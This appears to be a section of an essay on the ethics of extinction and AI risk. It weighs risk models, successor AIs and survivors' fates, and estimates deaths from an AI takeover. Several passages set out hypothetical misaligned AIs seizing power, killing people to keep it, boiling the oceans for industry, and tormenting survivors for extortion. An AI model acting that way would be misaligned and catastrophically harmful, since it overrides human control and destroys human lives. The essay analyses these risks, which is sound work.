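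Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter morally and that a good life benefits the person who lives it. But she thinks his argument also needs the premise that a loss counts against an outcome even if the person who suffers it never exists in that outcome. She defends the opposite rule, that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if the person exists in it at some time. Someone hit by a car exists in the world where the accident happens, so the loss counts. Roberts could have had a third child but didn't, and on her rule that child's loss doesn't count against the actual world, because the child never exists in it.

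Nearly everyone agrees that it is bad to create a child who will be miserable, and McMahan also asks why it isn't bad not to create one who would be happy. On Roberts's rule, the cases differ because the miserable child exists in the outcome where it is badly off, but the happy child doesn't exist in the outcome where it misses out.

Roberts shows that McMahan's conclusion doesn't follow from the points she grants him. She doesn't show that the pill would be harmless, and someone who is certain that it would be a disaster can treat that conviction as evidence against her rule. Someone who accepts the rule needs another reason to think extinction is worse than the deaths in it, such as unfinished projects or the value of humanity itself.

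Those reasons are harder to combine with neutrality about new people than they seem. Mogensen explains why with an example that builds on work by the philosopher John Broome:

- Outcome 1: Afryea exists alone, with a welfare of 5.
- Outcome 2: Afryea has 6, and Beom-seok also exists, with 1.
- Outcome 3: Afryea and Beom-seok both have 5.

Outcome 3 differs from outcome 1 only in adding Beom-seok, so if adding people is neutral, outcome 3 isn't better than outcome 1. But outcome 3 is better than outcome 2, because the same two people have more welfare in total and share it equally. So outcome 2 can't be better than outcome 1, because then outcome 3 would be too. Yet Afryea is better off in outcome 2 than in outcome 1, and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out other changes.

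Humanity's survival would similarly bring some good things, such as the continuation of science, along with billions of new people. If adding those people is neutral, it might cancel out the good things and leave survival no better than extinction. Critics of neutrality also say that if happy lives count for nothing and miserable lives count against the future, extinction must be an improvement, because some future people are bound to be miserable. Defenders have a reply, since greedy neutrality can cancel out that badness too.

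### How long the future would last

Missing lives clearly count for totalists, but it is less clear how many extinction would prevent. Like an individual death, extinction removes only the future that would otherwise have happened. Bostrom's total requires a billion years of survival, which would be very unlikely if the risk of extinction were high and stayed high.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, explores this with a model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value v, and each century brings the same risk r of extinction. Humanity has a 1−r chance of surviving the first century, a (1−r)² chance of surviving the first two, and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is:

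V = v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

A 20% risk per century makes the future worth four centuries, and a 0.1% risk makes it worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The risk falls from r to (1−f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself, plus V for everything afterwards:

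v + v(1−r)/r = v/r

The gain is therefore:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but less future to save. If v is the value of one century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth removes 2 percentage points and protects a future worth 5v, for a gain of 0.1v. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth removes only 0.1 percentage points but protects a future worth 100v, so the gain is also 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only v.

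If the same effort instead removed one percentage point of risk in either case, it would do twenty times as much good when the risk was 1%. So believing the risk is high makes reducing it seem less valuable.

The model also affects Parfit's comparison. Bostrom assumes a population of one billion living a century each, which gives a billion lives per century. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity can expect four more centuries, so extinction would prevent about 4 billion lives instead of ten million billion. Parfit's second gap would then be about half the size of the first. With 8 billion lives per century, extinction would prevent 32 billion, and the second gap would be larger, as Parfit claimed, but by a factor of about four instead of a million.

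Later centuries may be more valuable than this one. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad assumes that value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains 0.5v if the risk is 20% and 50v if it is 0.2%. If value grows faster, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first, the gain at a 20% risk is still only 4.5v.

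### Whether the risk will fall

Many people who think the risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If the danger is temporary, surviving it could lead to a very long future.

Thorstad adds this to the model. The risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. The future after the dangerous period is worth S = v(1−s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains:

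fv[1 − (1−r)^N] + fr(1−r)^(N−1) × S

The first part is the gain from the cut during the dangerous period, which is always less than v. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 16v. If the later risk is 0.01%, it gains 160v. The gain is this large only if the dangerous period is short. With a later risk of 0.1%, it drops to 2.8v if the period lasts ten centuries, and to about 0.1v, as in the original model, if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to do a lot to stay alive. If it lasts a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so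 you might as well enjoy the time you have.

When the dangerous period is short, reducing a high risk is again worth more than reducing a low one. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, cutting a 2% risk by a tenth gains about 2v, compared with 16v for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

Thorstad replies that nobody has given a good reason to expect such a steep fall. The present danger comes from powerful technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. He considers three reasons for optimism:

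- **Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts short on detail. Even perfect unity between nations would help only so much. A country with 5% of the world's population would have at most twenty times as many people to protect if it cared about everyone.
- **Wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, while the risks that worry people most come from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources in the best way.
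- **Space settlement.** Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for every existential risk combined. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth would be stopped by a few colonists on Mars.

In a note, Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, that AI might end the dangerous period, perhaps by giving control of civilisation to a single entity that could manage the risks. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may think this is the most likely way for the risk to fall quickly, so Thorstad's case is incomplete on AI.

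Doubting that the risk will fall also doesn't remove all the value of reducing it now. Someone who sees only a one in ten chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01% should still value cutting this century's risk by a tenth at about 16v, which is a tenth of the 160v it would be worth if they were certain. Thorstad's argument works best against people who assume both a high risk and an enormous future without explaining why the risk would fall.

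### What this implies about the cause

The number of future lives that extinction would prevent can change which hazard should get money first. In the earlier example, a billion dollars did as much good against hazard B, which kills everyone, as against hazard A, which kills a tenth of humanity, only if B's catastrophe counted as 80 billion deaths. If 8 billion people live in each century and the risk of extinction is a constant 20% per century, extinction would kill 8 billion people and prevent 32 billion future lives. If a prevented life counts as much as a death, the total is 40 billion, so A still comes first. At a constant 1% risk, humanity could expect 99 more centuries, so the total would be 800 billion, and a billion dollars would do ten times as much good against B as against A.

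The calculation is the same whether B is an engineered virus or a misaligned AI, at least if nothing of value outlived humanity. So this view favours work on hazards that could kill everyone, but doesn't rank one such hazard above another.

Ranking hazards by extinction risk requires facts about each one. Suppose a severe pandemic had a 10% chance of happening and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone if it did, while an AI catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening and a 1 in 2 chance of killing everyone. The pandemic would then carry a 0.01% risk of extinction and AI a 0.5% risk, so AI would be fifty times as likely to end humanity. If the numbers were reversed, the pandemic would rank first.

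## Whether what follows extinction depends on its cause

Two disasters that each kill all 8 billion people can leave very different worlds behind. A virus that infected only humans would leave chimpanzees, crows and octopuses alive. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and might use the rest of the Earth, and then other planets, for its own purposes. On an equivalence view, the aftermath makes no difference to how bad the extinction is. But someone who also counts the lost future has to consider how much of it each disaster would destroy.

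### What each cause leaves behind

If a pandemic killed all humans, another species might eventually evolve intelligence and build a civilisation. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, wrote in a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) that he thinks one probably would. He gives no evidence there, and good evidence would be hard to find. Apes and other clever animals would survive, and the Earth probably has hundreds of millions of habitable years left. But animals existed for more than half a billion years before any of them built a civilisation. We can't infer much about the odds from our own existence either, because only an intelligent species could ask the question.

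An asteroid big enough to kill every human would probably kill most other large animals too, so evolution would have to start again from an earlier stage. The impact that wiped out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago left small mammals alive, and people eventually evolved from them. A much larger impact might leave only microbes.

A misaligned AI could prevent life on Earth from recovering after human extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, lists boiling the oceans and taking apart the biosphere for energy and materials among the ways an AI's industrial expansion might kill people. Little could evolve after that. If the AI spread through space, it might also destroy life on other planets, which a virus or an asteroid impact on Earth could not do.

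MacAskill thinks an AI that disempowered humanity would almost certainly spread to the stars. He sees a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 to stop Earth-originating life from ever doing so, mainly because he counts the AI as Earth-originating life. A commenter replied by asking whether he had allowed for mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might destroy much of the biosphere before anyone builds AGI.

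Some people conclude from this that extinction by AI is the worst kind, because it takes the future from every other species as well as from us. Others conclude that it may be the least bad, because an intelligent civilisation would continue and its members might have good lives.

The disagreement depends on the expected value of what follows each kind of extinction, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the future humanity would otherwise have had is worth 100. If a pandemic causes extinction and there is a 50% chance that another species then evolves and creates a future worth 60, that chance is worth 30, so the expected loss is 70. If an AI causes extinction and its civilisation has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, the expected loss is 80, which is worse than the pandemic. If that chance is 40% instead, the expected loss is 60, and the pandemic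 is worse.

So an AI's civilisation must be worth more than whatever would have evolved without the AI, not just have some value. If the AI filled the universe with suffering, the loss would be greater than 100.

Boiling the oceans would also kill existing animals, so even someone who ignores future lives can think it worse than a virus that spares them. But if wild animals mostly suffer, as JKM finds plausible in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* (2026), an AI that kept animal life from evolving again might do some good.

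### Who counts as humanity

Whether an AI that replaced us would have caused human extinction depends on what "human" means. EA Forum's *Human extinction* defines extinction as the destruction of all members of the species *Homo sapiens*, so a virus or an AI would cause it by killing everyone. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". An AI built on Earth would fit that definition, as would a civilisation that later evolved from octopuses, so humanity would survive even if the AI killed every person.

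Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. On their definition, an AI that replaced us might continue humanity, but only if it counted as our descendant and mattered morally at least about as much as we do.

Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that humanity can end even if *Homo sapiens* survives. She imagines three such cases: a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population; a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason; and a world where every human life is wretched.

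Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. This is because, if humanity were defined only by what people can do, machines with the same abilities could carry it on without us.

| What happens | Species definition | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
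| An AI with no moral status replaces everyone | Extinct | Not extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| A conscious, flourishing AI replaces everyone | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct, if it counts as our descendant | Extinct |
| Everyone lives on in misery | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct | Extinct |

Two people can therefore agree that we should prevent human extinction while disagreeing about whether to build a machine that replaces us. MacAskill says that AI safety is about who will guide the future, not about preventing extinction in the sense relevant to longtermists. This would seem strange to someone who uses the species definition, since AI might kill everyone.

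Whether humanity goes extinct doesn't determine how bad any of these outcomes is. For Bostrom, an AI takeover that humanity survives would still be an existential catastrophe if the AI wasted the future.

Finneron-Burns holds that human extinction is no better if other intelligent life succeeds us than if none does. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why human bodies should matter. It may make no difference from the point of view of the universe whether humans or robots write symphonies, but it can matter to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This is a good reason to prefer a human future, but a weaker reason to give a successor's future no value, since people can care most about their own families and still value strangers' lives.

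### Whether an AI successor would have value

The case for an AI successor starts from impartiality. If good lives are what matter, it shouldn't matter whether humans or machines live them. Every generation dies and leaves the world to others who didn't exist before, and replacement by AI would be similar in that respect. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life, by contrast, would leave no successor. The philosopher Derek Shiller takes this reasoning furthest. In a 2017 paper that Finneron-Burns quotes, he argues that if AIs would live much better lives than ours, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to free up resources for them.

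The case is stronger if humanity's own future would be bad. JKM worries that people might take factory farming to other planets or create digital minds that suffer. Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for digital minds, which we might also see mainly as tools. JKM cites Tom Davidson's argument that a takeover by humans could be worse than one by AI, since current AI systems are nicer than people and future ones will be more competent. JKM calls this contentious, because an AI that is nice in training may not stay nice after a takeover.

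There are two main reasons to doubt that a successor would have value. The first is that it might not be conscious. An AI could run factories across the galaxy without anyone experiencing anything, and if only welfare matters, that future would be no better than an empty one. Functionalists think consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of, so they can accept that an AI might be conscious. But they still have to show that the AI performs the right computations, which may not be the ones it needs for planning and engineering.

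The other reason is that a conscious AI might have goals that have little to do with anyone's welfare, and fill the universe with machinery instead of good lives. Defenders of the successor reply that nobody knows what an AI civilisation would be like. They say it could equally be better than ours, and that assuming it would be worse is just a bias towards our own species.

But ignorance doesn't make the two equally likely to be good. Many possible goals have nothing to do with welfare, and an AI pursuing one of them would create good lives only by accident. People can be cruel, but they usually care about the welfare of at least some others. A successor trained on human writing may have absorbed some of that concern. Hutchinson observes that current models understand human aims much better than many people expected ten years ago, though a model could understand what people want without caring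 about it.

How the AI came to power also matters. Shiller's argument is about minds that people would create because those minds would live well, not about a misaligned AI that seized power. If a misaligned AI killed 8 billion people when it could have spared them while giving up almost nothing, we should expect it to care little about other beings, perhaps including any it later created. An AI that took over without killing anyone would be a better candidate for a worthwhile successor, but humanity would not be extinct in that case.

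### How many people an AI takeover would kill

An AI takeover might leave survivors. In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50% of the people then alive would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He uses "death" broadly, to include scanning people's brains into computers in a way they wouldn't accept on reflection, or rewiring people without their informed consent until they are someone else.

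Redwood Research separates three ways people might die:

- **Industrial expansion.** The AIs' factories and power plants make the Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt sees a 25% chance that this kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
- **The takeover itself.** Killing people may help an AI to seize or keep power, and failed attempts could also kill many. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
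- **A wish to kill.** The AIs might want people dead, or want to change them in ways that amount to killing them. He gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.

He combines these into a 25% chance of extinction and a 75% chance of survivors. In the cases with survivors, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share is therefore:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

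In his estimate for industrial expansion, Greenblatt assumes that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by less than a billionth. He sees an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to accept this loss. They might care slightly about people. Other beings, such as aliens they met later, might also compensate them for keeping us alive.

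He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, or be in a race with each other that they couldn't stop. Sparing humanity might also be such a low priority that they never did it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. Allowing for the chance that the AIs have a stronger motive, or don't want rapid expansion at all, raises the overall chance of human survival to about 75%. Even then, people might survive only in shelters while the oceans boiled outside.

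A reader of the notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance of any such motive at 10–15% at most. The reader argues that an AI would care about people for their own sake only if its training had mostly succeeded, and in that case it probably wouldn't have taken over. An AI with distorted human values might prefer crude simulations of happy people to real people. If the reader is right, industrial expansion would kill nearly everyone in most takeovers.

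Others object that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy, and that an AI that slightly preferred a world with people in it might prefer the galaxy even more. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI willing to give up that share of its resources, however large it is in absolute terms. He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural, since most people wouldn't exterminate a planet of aliens to gain another galaxy. The main dispute is whether AIs would resemble people in this respect.

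Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks an AI takeover would probably kill either very few people or everyone. He expects people to fight rather than let the oceans boil, so either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that do kill people, roughly half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

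Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He says this means a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That figure seems to leave out the 63% case, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89% if half of people die in the middle case. Greenblatt's 50% average includes takeovers that kill almost nobody, so part of the gap between the two estimates may come from what each counts as a takeover.

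MacAskill is more optimistic than either. He thinks that if humans lose power to AI, the species has a more than 50% chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps 80% or more. He points out that current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%, not 99%.

These numbers are informed guesses, and there is no past takeover to check them against. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about them should change what people do. He may be right for someone who cares mostly about the far future, since the AIs would control it whether or not anyone survived. But the difference between a 50% and an 89% chance of dying is large for someone who wants to live through the takeover.

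### Survivors without power, and lives worse than death

Permanent disempowerment could be comfortable for the people who survived a takeover. MacAskill expects that in most cases people in general would feel fairly content with losing power, and an AI might keep them healthier than any government has. But they could no longer change their situation, or object if the AI changed how it treated them.

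This kind of rule could last much longer than a human dictatorship. Hutchinson notes that dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died of natural causes, and that AGI might make rulers immortal. She has human rulers in mind, but an AI wouldn't die of old age either. She adds that new technology has often upset the balance of power, so permanent control isn't guaranteed.

Some survivors might have lives worse than death. Greenblatt mentions this possibility but gives no probability for it. In one scenario he considers, an AI torments people, or threatens to, in order to extort something from another powerful being that cares about humans.

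The four-step argument measures a catastrophe by adding up what people lose by dying. But in an AI takeover, how much people lose can depend on how the survivors live as well as on how many people die. A woman of thirty who would have lived to ninety loses sixty good years if she is killed. If an AI instead keeps her alive for sixty years in a state as bad as her life would have been good, she loses the good years and endures sixty bad ones, so her loss is twice as great as if she had died. If it uses advanced medicine to keep her in that state for six hundred years, her loss equals 660 good years, eleven times what she would have lost by dying. But a contented survivor might lose very little, or even gain if the AI cured her diseases.

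The same number of deaths is still equally bad whatever the cause, but we can no longer measure the harm by the death toll alone. A takeover that killed nobody could be worse for the people living under it than a pandemic that killed everyone, or better for them than no catastrophe at all.

Even a small chance of the worst outcome could matter a great deal. If a takeover gives the woman a 50% chance of dying, she loses 30 good years in expectation. A 1% chance of the six-hundred-year outcome adds 6.6 years to that loss, and a 5% chance adds 33, more than the 30 from the risk of death. Leaving such lives out could therefore be a serious mistake, but we can't conclude from this calculation that they should dominate our concern about AI, because nobody has a reliable way to choose between 1%, 5% and a far smaller number.

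The value of an AI successor matters mainly to people with an impersonal view, but lives worse than death also matter on a person-affecting view, because existing people would live them. An equivalence theorist who counts suffering as well as early death has to include them. So someone who sees nothing bad in the state of being extinct could still think an AI takeover worse than a virus that killed everyone.

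Other disasters can leave people wishing they had died. Survivors of a nuclear war might starve, and a totalitarian regime can torture its prisoners, but without new technology their suffering would end within a normal lifespan. Like a misaligned AI, a small group of people with a perfectly obedient superintelligence could keep everyone else in servitude. They would have no economic need to, since machines could do all the work, but people have often wanted to dominate others for its own sake. Making AI more obedient wouldn't prevent this and might make it easier.

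## The case that AGI is a leading threat to people now alive

If AGI is likely enough to kill people who are already alive, it deserves concern even if future generations count for nothing. A pseudonymous 2022 post, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk), made this case by comparing its author's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe with his chance of dying of anything else. He was 23 and lived in Britain. He was annoyed that people called AI safety a longtermist cause, because newcomers then got stuck arguing about whether future people matter. He thought common-sense morality and a few beliefs about AI were enough to justify concern.

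### The 2022 calculation

The author counted any death within 30 years, by 2052, as dying young. He took his dates for AGI from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report, Biological Anchors, estimated how much computing power AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers could afford it.

The risk came from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who broke the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070. He gave each a rough probability, assuming the ones before it were true:

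1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand power and outperform people at important tasks: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion: 65%.
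5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. The author of the post left out the first claim, because Cotra's dates already covered it, and got the risk of catastrophe once AGI exists:

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9%

Cotra's dates implied a chance of about 47% that AGI would arrive by 2052, so his risk of dying from AI by then was 3.7%. British life tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying of what he called natural causes, though the tables also include accidents and suicides. AI's share of the total was therefore:

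3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) ≈ 41%

He would probably survive all 30 years, but if he died, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause. Ordinary causes together were more likely to kill him than AI was, but he noted that no single one accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, so the largest posed a risk to him of at most 1.3%, about a third of the risk from AI.

A reader found a small mistake in the calculation, which didn't account for the chance that the author would die of something else before AI could kill him. Since he had at least a 94.7% chance of surviving ordinary causes up to any given year, correcting this can't bring the share below about 40%.

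### How the inputs have aged

When the post appeared in July 2022, its number from Carlsmith was already out of date, because he had raised his estimate for 2070 from about 5% to more than 10% in May. Cotra's dates were out of date by August. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports that she brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward by ten years and gave it a 60% chance of arriving by 2050.

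If Carlsmith's first probability stayed at 65%, his new total implied a risk of at least 15% once such systems exist. Combining that with Cotra's 60% would have raised the author's risk of dying from AI to about 9%, and AI's share of the total to over 60%.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews Cotra's report and concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her main error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when efficiency actually tripled each year. A later version of her model with corrected growth rates puts AGI in 2030.

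Some forecasters have also recently come to expect faster progress in AI programming. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moves his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that the software forecasts she made in January already look much too conservative.

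Earlier dates for AGI have only a limited effect on a 30-year calculation. Even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2052, a 7.9% risk of catastrophe would make AI's share of the total 60%. For someone confident that AGI will arrive within the period, the result depends almost entirely on how dangerous they think it is. Carlsmith has become more worried about that danger. In a 2025 post about leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits.

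### Objections to the 41%

The reader who found the mistake also raised a more basic objection, that ranking causes by their share of early deaths treats life after 2052 as worthless. People who die young rarely die of Alzheimer's disease, so buses account for a larger share of early deaths than of all deaths, but that is no reason to care more about buses and less about Alzheimer's.

The author replied that people who die young lose more years of life. Someone who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, but a young man who avoids being hit by a bus may live another 60 years. We can measure this loss without a cut-off date. If an AI catastrophe would shorten the author's life by about 40 years on average, a 3.7% risk reduces his life expectancy by about a year and a half. This seems a better measure than the 41%, which doesn't reflect how likely an early death is.

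More seriously, the calculation treats every existential catastrophe as fatal. Carlsmith estimated the chance that people permanently lose power, not the chance that they die. If a takeover kills, on average, half of the people alive, as Redwood Research guesses, the risk of death from AI falls from 3.7% to about 1.9%, and AI's share falls to 26%. AI would still be more likely to kill the author than any single ordinary cause.

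The calculation leaves out the ways AI could kill people without taking over. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert sees a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. But 50 deaths among 8 billion people would be one in 160 million, so this adds little to anyone's personal risk unless the event is far larger than the minimum.

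Other readers objected to comparing the two numbers at all, because life tables are based on recorded deaths and nobody has ever died in an AI takeover. If the AI figure were ten times too high, AI's share would be about 6.5%, and if it were ten times too low, about 87%. One reader argued that with a range that wide, nobody should claim that AI is the most likely cause of an early death.

The author answered that life tables are also uncertain as forecasts, since they assume that medicine, war and disease will stay as they are. He also argued that people should act on even a very uncertain estimate unless they have reason to think it is too high or too low. Uncertainty can even raise the risk. If he thought 0.37% and 37% were equally likely to be right, his risk of dying would be the average, 18.7%, about five times his original estimate. But 37% would be right only if AGI caused a fatal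 catastrophe about 79% of the time, so treating the two figures as equally likely would itself be pessimistic.

He did have a reason to suspect that the estimates were too high. As he acknowledged, almost everyone who had seriously estimated these risks belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways to do good, and people drawn to the subject were likely to be worried already. This is a better objection than uncertainty alone, which is no reason to expect the estimates to be too high rather than too low.

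The calculation also left out every other catastrophe. One reader added nuclear war, assuming a 0.39% chance each year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that a given British person would die in it. Over 30 years this comes to a 5.7% risk of death, higher than the risk from either ordinary causes or AI. AI would then account for 25% of the total risk. The reader acknowledged that others put the risk of nuclear war much lower.

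The result surprised the author, and he corrected the post. He had considered only disasters that could end humanity, not smaller ones that could still kill him. He kept his claim that AI is a real danger to people alive today, but added that nobody should take the post as an argument for putting AI ahead of other global catastrophic risks.

### The calculation with current estimates

One low and one high set of estimates show how much the answer still varies. The low set starts from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them gave a median probability of 5% that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question had no deadline, so suppose that half of this risk falls within the next 30 years. If such a catastrophe kills half of the people alive on average,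 the risk of death is:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%

The high set starts from 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk, who answered a survey in February 2026. Their median was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and they expected AGI in about 2033. Suppose that nine-tenths of the risk falls within 30 years and that a catastrophe kills 89% of people on average, which is Levin's figure for an AI takeover:

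0.25 × 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 20%

For a man of 23, the estimated chance of dying of ordinary causes can stay at 5.3%. A man of 70 is almost certain to die within 30 years whatever happens with AI. He can expect to live for roughly half that time, so if the AI risk is spread evenly over the 30 years, his chance of being killed by AI is about half the younger man's. Since almost all men his age will die within the period, that chance is also roughly AI's share of their deaths.

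| Estimates | Risk of death from AI over 30 years, man of 23 | AI's share of his risk of death | AI's share for a man of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.25% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 2022 post | 3.7% | 41% | 2% |
| High | 20% | 79% | 10% |

The high figure for the older man should probably be somewhat higher, because if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, most of the danger would come while he is likely to be alive. Even so, AI could be one of the main threats to a student's life and a minor one to her grandfather's, even if both accept the same forecast. AI's share of the younger man's risk of death would also fall over a longer period, because his chance of dying of something else approaches 100% as he ages.

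Even the low set makes AI about as dangerous to a man of 23 as the largest ordinary cause of death. But that result depends on using the researchers' median. Their mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some gave very high answers. Using the mean would raise the 23-year-old's risk to about 4% and AI's share to 43%, almost the same as in 2022. Someone who thought his risk of dying from AI was only 0.1% would put AI's share at about 2%, and would have little reason to call AI a leading threat.

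### Whether a child is likelier to die from AI than to finish high school

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the danger is far greater than any of these estimates. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the book's website, they write that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to graduate from high school. They also think the reader is likely to die from AI, perhaps within a few years.

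They don't give the probabilities behind this, but we can work out what it requires. Suppose that 90% of children would finish high school if AI never harmed them. If AI has a probability *p* of killing a child before graduation, the chance of graduating is 0.9 × (1 − *p*). If AI could kill the child only before graduation, the claim would be true when:

*p* > 0.9 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 47%

The child could also graduate and die from AI later. If AI had a 30% chance of killing the child before graduation, the chance of graduating would be 63%, so the lifetime risk of dying from AI would have to be above 63%. If AI posed no danger before graduation, the lifetime risk would have to be above 90%. So the claim requires at least a 47% chance of death from AI within about 18 years, or a higher one over a lifetime.

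That is more than twice the high estimate of 20%, over little more than half the time. It would also require about a 95% chance of a takeover before graduation if the takeover killed only half of the children and the rest still finished school. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so they wouldn't accept the assumption that half would survive.

*If Anyone Builds It* supports the claim mainly by pointing to how hard companies are trying to build superintelligence. Investors spend tens of billions of dollars on making AI more capable, but not on engineering deadlier viruses. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to nuclear power plants that become more profitable as their uranium becomes more enriched, until at some unknown level they ignite the atmosphere. The comparison explains why companies might not stop in time, but it doesn't show that the dangerous level exists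 or that companies will reach it within 18 years, and the claim about high school needs both.

Some people give probabilities near 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer between 40% and 60% among attendees before a public event on AI risk at Harvard. But these people had chosen to attend, and their answers also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but loses power.

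### Why a high personal risk gives one person little selfish reason to act

Even if a man faces a 20% risk of dying from AI, working on AI safety improves his own chances only by as much as his work lowers that risk. Suppose that a whole career in AI safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a million. If he would lose 45 years of life in that catastrophe, his life expectancy rises by 45 millionths of a year, or about 24 minutes. If healthier habits would lower his risk of dying over the next 30 years by one percentage point, they would do 10,000 times as much for his own survival.

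He gains so little because he shares the benefit with everyone else. The same career saves 8,000 people in expectation, one-millionth of the 8 billion now alive. He is just as safe if others solve the problem without him. The 2022 post compares this to climate change, which can seriously harm a person who can do almost nothing about it alone.

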